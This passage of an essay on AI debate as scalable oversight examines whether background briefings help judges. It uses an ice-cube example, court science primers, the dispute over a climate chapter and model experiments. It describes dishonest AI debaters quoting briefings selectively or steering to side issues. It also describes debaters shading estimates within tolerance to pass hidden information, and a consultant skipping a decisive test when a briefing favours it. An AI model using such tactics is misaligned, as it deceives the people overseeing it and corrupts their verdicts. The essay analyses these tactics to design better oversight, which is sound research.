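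Relevance is harder to test in advance, but researchers can measure it on finished debates by deleting the sentences most closely related to the dispute. If accuracy doesn't change, either those sentences weren't helping the judge or the judge wasn't using the briefing at all. Giving the same judge a briefing from a different question helps to separate these explanations, because a judge that doesn't use briefings will be equally accurate with any of them.

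Requiring the judge to point to evidence may encourage checking. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge missed only slightly more errors. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on long documents from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful. A debate judge could cite a numbered sentence from the briefing whenever it accepts or rejects a debater's claim.

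Citing a sentence from the briefing doesn't prove that the judge applied it. A better test is to keep the briefing the same and change the case, as with the ice cube that contains a bubble and the one that contains a pebble. A judge that has applied the principle should give a different answer for each.

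## Who writes the briefing and how debaters respond to it

A judge can apply a briefing correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if its writer slanted it, even unintentionally. Debaters who can read the briefing may also adapt their arguments to it.

### How true sentences can lean

Both of these briefings on the ice cube with the air bubble contain only true sentences.

| Briefing | Answer it suggests |
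|---|---|
| Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. When an object in a glass displaces more water, the level rises. Ice that loses its trapped air settles lower in the water. | The level rises |
| A floating object displaces its own weight of water. Melting does not change the weight of the ice. Trapped air weighs almost nothing. | The level stays the same |

The first briefing misleads mainly because it leaves out the rule about weight. Adding the rule would help, but its position could matter. Readers who see it first can check the other sentences against it. If it comes last, they may have already decided that the water rises and may interpret the rule to fit, much as mock jurors distorted new evidence in favour of the side they thought was ahead.

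Definitions can also favor one side. A briefing could define "displacement" for the ice alone or for the ice with its air. These are the same for a solid cube, so a physics textbook could use either definition, but in the bubble debate the ice-alone definition supports the dishonest debater's trick. Defining "displacement" at all also suggests that the dispute is about displacement, which disadvantages an honest debater who wants to argue from water pressure.

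A reader who checked the first briefing sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong with it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a similar loophole for debaters. In the formal procedure they study, one debater estimates the probability of each step in a long computation. The opponent can challenge any estimate, and the judge then checks it by sampling, ruling against the debater only if the error exceeds a small tolerance. A debater can therefore bias every estimate slightly, within the tolerance, and still win.

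A debater's shaded estimates can convey information about something the judge was never asked to decide. The amount of information grows with the square of the shading and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a debater who shades half as much needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the opponent compares estimates across rounds and looks for a persistent lean.

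This is a mathematical result about what a transcript reveals, and the verdict can still be correct. It doesn't show that framing misleads real judges. But small leans can also add up in a briefing. Ten independent sentences that each favour an answer by 1.1 to 1 together favour it by about 2.6 to 1, enough to make an undecided judge 72% sure of it. Testing the briefing on separate readers would reveal the combined lean, but not whether it favoured the correct answer, because nobody knows that answer when debate is in real use.

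### Independent experts and general primers

British courts use neutral background written by independent experts. The Royal Society's *Courtroom science primers launched today* (2017) announced short, plain-English primers for judges. The first ones cover DNA analysis and identifying people on CCTV from the way they walk. Leading scientists write the primers, and scientists and legal practitioners review them. The councils of the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh then approve them, according to the Royal Society's *Science in the interests of justice conference*.

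Each primer covers a technique rather than a particular case, so its writers have less opportunity to favour one party. But The Forensic Institute's *Guides on Expert Evidence for judges* questions whether the process was unbiased, and asks what a judge should do when an expert's testimony conflicts with a primer. A debate would need a rule for such conflicts. If the briefing always prevailed, an honest debater couldn't correct a mistake in it. Letting debaters challenge the briefing would mean the judge had to settle disputes about material meant to help them judge, but it still seems safer, provided that the challenger has to identify the sentence and explain what is wrong with it.

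Some evidence suggests that general teaching can work. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) describes a short lesson on what a study must show to establish that one thing caused another. The cause must come first, the two must vary together, and nothing else may explain the link. Mock jurors, some of whom had received the lesson, watched a trial about a product that might cause lung disease. The main evidence was either a well-designed experiment or one that failed one of these requirements. Jurors without the lesson could not tell the good experiment from the bad ones, while those who had received it judged the research better, and their verdicts reflected this.

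The lesson did not mention the case, so it was more like a briefing than most of the other successful lessons for jurors were. But the researchers knew that the trial would depend on causation. Someone writing about floating objects before knowing the question might choose reasonable principles and still leave out the effect of trapped air.

### Approval by both sides

Judges in American patent cases sometimes receive a technical tutorial. Hans and Saks describe three ways to produce one: each side's experts can explain the science, the parties can agree on a neutral expert, or the parties can prepare a report or video together. Hans and Saks knew of no research on whether these tutorials work.

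An organiser could easily show the draft briefing to both debaters and ask for objections. Each has a reason to look for bias towards the other's answer. But a debater defending a false answer also has a reason to object to any fact that would expose it. In the ice-cube debate, that debater would want to remove "trapped air weighs almost nothing". If both sides had a veto, they might agree only on a glossary, so it would be better to let them comment and leave the decision to someone else.

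Approving a briefing's wording may not be enough to make it neutral. In 2002 the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, released a 17-minute video for jurors about what patents are and how the patent office works. Hans and Saks report that critics accepted the script but objected to the pictures. Shots of hard-working examiners seemed to favour patent holders, while shots of piled-up applications seemed to favour the companies they were suing. Mock jurors still appeared to learn from the video. In sessions run by a consulting firm, the share who said they did not understand what a patent claim was fell from 57% to 4%, and the share who knew that a judge or jury could invalidate a patent rose from 24% to 63%. These figures compare the same people before and after the video and do not show whether their verdicts improved.

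Official approval can also make a text more persuasive. In another experiment that Hans and Saks describe, people rated expert evidence more highly when they believed a judge had screened it. A debate judge who is told that both sides approved a briefing may likewise be less willing to question it.

Organisers of deliberative polls use a similar safeguard, often asking advocates from different sides to review the briefing materials first. They survey a random sample of citizens, give them the balanced materials, let them discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a related exercise in 2003, a small Australian citizens' jury on a rainforest road. They found that jurors' opinions changed more while they were gathering information than during their later discussions. But the jurors also visited the site and heard expert witnesses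 during the information phase, so the study doesn't show how much reading alone changed anyone's mind.

Paired briefings that lean opposite ways could also be useful outside experiments, with half of the judges reading each version. If the two groups reached different verdicts, that would show that the choice of background mattered, but not which group was right. Giving every judge both briefings would be more like adding another round of debate, and it would present the two accounts as equally sound when one might be much better supported.

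### The dispute over a climate chapter

That last problem is part of a dispute over the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the US National Academies produce for American judges. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) quotes Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, as saying that she used the manual "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me." So background can replace an argument as well as help a judge follow it.

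The fourth edition, published in December 2025, included the manual's first chapter on climate science. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the center to withdraw the chapter, and the center did so on 6 February. The National Academy of Sciences kept its own copy online until August. It then announced an independent review of how the chapter had been produced, but not of whether climate science is valid (*NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to examine the academies' federal funding (Clark, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, 2026). Given that pressure, the removals are weak evidence that the chapter was slanted.

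The attorneys general argued that the chapter treated disputed matters as settled, for example by stating that people have "unequivocally" warmed the climate. Wentz and Horton (2026), who wrote the chapter, reply in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* that this is the only climate finding they presented as settled, and that they took no position on whether climate change caused the injury in any particular lawsuit. A general finding like this can be neutral in the same way as Archimedes' principle, even if it weakens one party's case.

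The attorneys general also complained that the authors had not consulted experts with opposing views. David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that authors should be balanced but need not present every viewpoint. He compared this to a chapter on the measles vaccine, which would not have to include people who oppose vaccination. Giving a poorly supported view equal space would mislead a judge about the state of the evidence.

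The science of linking particular events or damage to climate change raises a harder problem, because it is much closer to what courts have to decide. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) describes emails released by the House Judiciary Committee about how this material was prepared. The academies first invited Michael Burger, a lawyer who represents governments suing fossil fuel companies, to write the chapter, and suggested basing it on a 2020 article he had written with Wentz and Horton. The committee overseeing the manual decided that Burger should not be an author because of his legal work, but according to Pielke he continued to contribute. Pielke also reports that more than 40% of the text in the sections on extreme weather attribution came from the 2020 article, which the chapter acknowledged in a footnote.

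Pielke criticizes the chapter, and the committee's report attacks what it calls special interests, so their account is not neutral either. Marcia McNutt, the academy's president, defended the chapter, saying it had passed review by judges and scientists. But removing someone's name from a text does not remove that person's influence on what it covers. Peer reviewers might confirm that every statement is accurate without knowing who chose the material or why. A record of a debate briefing's sources, drafts and contributors would let others check how the writer selected the material.

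Leaving judges without background also has a drawback. In an open letter that appears in *Political Attack*, twenty-eight of the manual's co-authors argued that judges need an independent baseline to evaluate the parties' framing and selective use of research. A debate judge without a briefing lacks such a baseline for evaluating the debaters' arguments.

### When an AI writes the briefing

Training a model through debate could require thousands of briefings, far more than experts could write. An AI would probably have to write most of them, and it might make the same mistakes as the debaters.

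Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of briefings contain a factual error favouring the wrong answer. The dishonest debater has no reason to object, so the error goes unchallenged if the honest debater makes the same mistake. If the honest debater's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, and it would get the same fact wrong 10% of the time, this happens in 1% of debates. If the honest debater is a copy of the writer and shares 80% of its errors, it happens in 8%. In those debates, a judge following Barnes and colleagues' instruction to accept any claim both sides agree on would accept a false one.

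Using a different model as the writer should help, but models from different developers may still have learned the same misconception. An organiser could ask the debater model to check each sentence in the briefing before assigning it a side. This would catch some of the writer's mistakes, but not those the two models share. Finding shared mistakes requires a source outside both models, such as an expert check of a sample of briefings, a reliable reference work or an experiment. The research questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers in Recchia and colleagues' study had a related weakness, since they often pointed people away from its mistakes.

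### How debaters can use a briefing

A briefing makes some false claims much easier to refute. An honest debater with 100 words per speech might need half of them to explain Archimedes' principle. With a numbered briefing, the debater can cite the relevant sentence by number and use the rest of the speech to explain the opponent's mistake. Misstating the principle would also be risky for the opponent, because the judge could see without help that the claim contradicts the briefing.

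The dishonest debater would therefore avoid that mistake and might instead quote the briefing selectively, citing the rule that more displacement raises the water level but not the rule that a floating object displaces its own weight. The honest debater could expose this by citing the omitted rule. Arguments about something the briefing doesn't cover are harder to answer.

For example, the dishonest debater could stop talking about the bubble and point out that tap water contains dissolved minerals. Pure ice would melt into water slightly less dense than the tap water around it, so the level would rise. This is true, but the rise would be far too small to see in a glass. The honest debater would have to explain density without help from the briefing. Without a briefing, the dishonest debater might have used the displacement trick, which the honest debater had prepared for.

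Researchers cannot measure this kind of adaptation from finished transcripts, so a second experiment would need new debates. In one group, nobody would receive the briefing, in another only the judge would, and in a third both the judge and the debaters would. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the honest side gains more from citing the briefing than the dishonest side gains from working around it. Keeping the briefing secret during training would not prevent adaptation for long, because the debaters could learn from many verdicts what briefings usually contain.

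### When free information leaves an ideal judge worse off

Under Good's theorem, an ideal judge never expects to do worse by reading free information, provided that reading it does not change the other evidence. A consultancy example shows what can happen when reading the information does change that evidence.

Suppose a consultant wants its answer accepted but does not know whether the answer is right. It can run a conclusive test, and the judge will see the result. The judge starts 40% sure of the answer. An accurate briefing is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%, and the consultant can read the briefing.

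| Briefing | Judge's confidence in the answer | Does the consultant run the test? | Judge is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Yes, because the judge would otherwise reject the answer | 100% |
| Unfavourable | 20% | Yes, for the same reason | 100% |
| Favourable | 60% | No, because the judge already intends to accept the answer | 60% |

The judge is correct 80% of the time on average with the briefing, compared with 100% without it. Accuracy falls because the consultant no longer needs to run the test when the briefing is favourable. The judge makes no error in reasoning, the briefing is accurate, and reading it takes no effort. Without a consultant, the same briefing would raise the judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%, as the theorem predicts.

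Hiding the contents of the briefing from the consultant would lower the judge's accuracy to 70%. If the consultant knew only that a briefing existed, it would never run the test, because the test would reduce the judge's chance of accepting the answer from 50% to 40%. Without the test, the judge would accept the answer whenever the briefing was favourable.

In this example, an opposing debater solves the problem. When the briefing favours answer A, B's debater will lose unless someone runs the test, so B's debater runs it. The judge is then correct every time, with or without the briefing. A briefing could therefore be less harmful in debate than in consultancy, but only if the side that needs the evidence can produce it. If only A's debater could run the test, or if B's debater lacked the words to explain it, the loss of accuracy would return. A judge could also prevent this loss by announcing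 beforehand that they will reject any answer without a test.

### Finding the disputed point before writing the briefing

Someone who writes the briefing after the debaters have identified their disagreement would not have to guess what matters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that could show the writer where the debaters disagree, although they did not use briefings.

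The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two paired models disagreed and one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In disagreement resolution, both models were told to look for the truth. Over up to five turns, they identified the premise or step on which they disagreed, reconsidered their confidence, and kept their own answer or adopted the other model's. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

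| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution reportedly scored 12.9 percentage points higher than debate. Debate was a weak baseline, because choosing between the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time. Disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than accepting the stronger model's answer, although a real judge might not know which model was stronger.

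The average gain was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, two independent consultants gave better results than disagreement resolution. In another test with that pair, disagreement resolution raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points but left the stronger judges slightly less accurate than debate did.

The procedure had the models look for the disputed point and also let them change sides, so the comparison with debate cannot show how much of the gain came from each change. At least 96% of the discussions ended in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from models agreeing on a wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models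 generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They do not expect the procedure to protect against a dishonest model any better than debate does.

A debate could still search for the disputed point without requiring the debaters to agree. The debaters would each give an opening speech, then state in one sentence the claim they disagree on. Someone else would write a short briefing on that claim, the debaters would reply, and the judge would decide. Hans and Saks describe a similar practice in some Australian and Canadian courts, known as "hot-tubbing", which begins with the experts meeting before the trial without the parties or their lawyers. This meeting could help identify where the experts agree and disagree.

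In the ice-cube debate, the disputed claim might be that the trapped air does not count as part of the floating object. The briefing could address the displacement trick directly by explaining that Archimedes' principle applies to the whole object, including any air enclosed in it. This would take less time to read than a general introduction to floating, and the judge would have heard both sides before the briefing could influence their view.

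But a narrower briefing brings its writer closer to deciding the debate. Those two sentences on trapped air would nearly settle the ice-cube question, and a mistake in them would be hard to overcome. The writer would be less tempted to take sides if given only the disputed claim, without the speeches or the debaters' answers. The debaters should also have a chance to challenge the briefing before the verdict.

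A dishonest debater might refuse to name the real disagreement, or direct the writer to a side issue such as dissolved minerals. If the two debaters named different claims, the writer could cover both, but the briefing would be longer and less focused. An experiment could compare this later briefing with a general one given before the debate and with the same narrow text given at the end. It could use new debates so that the debaters could respond to the briefing.
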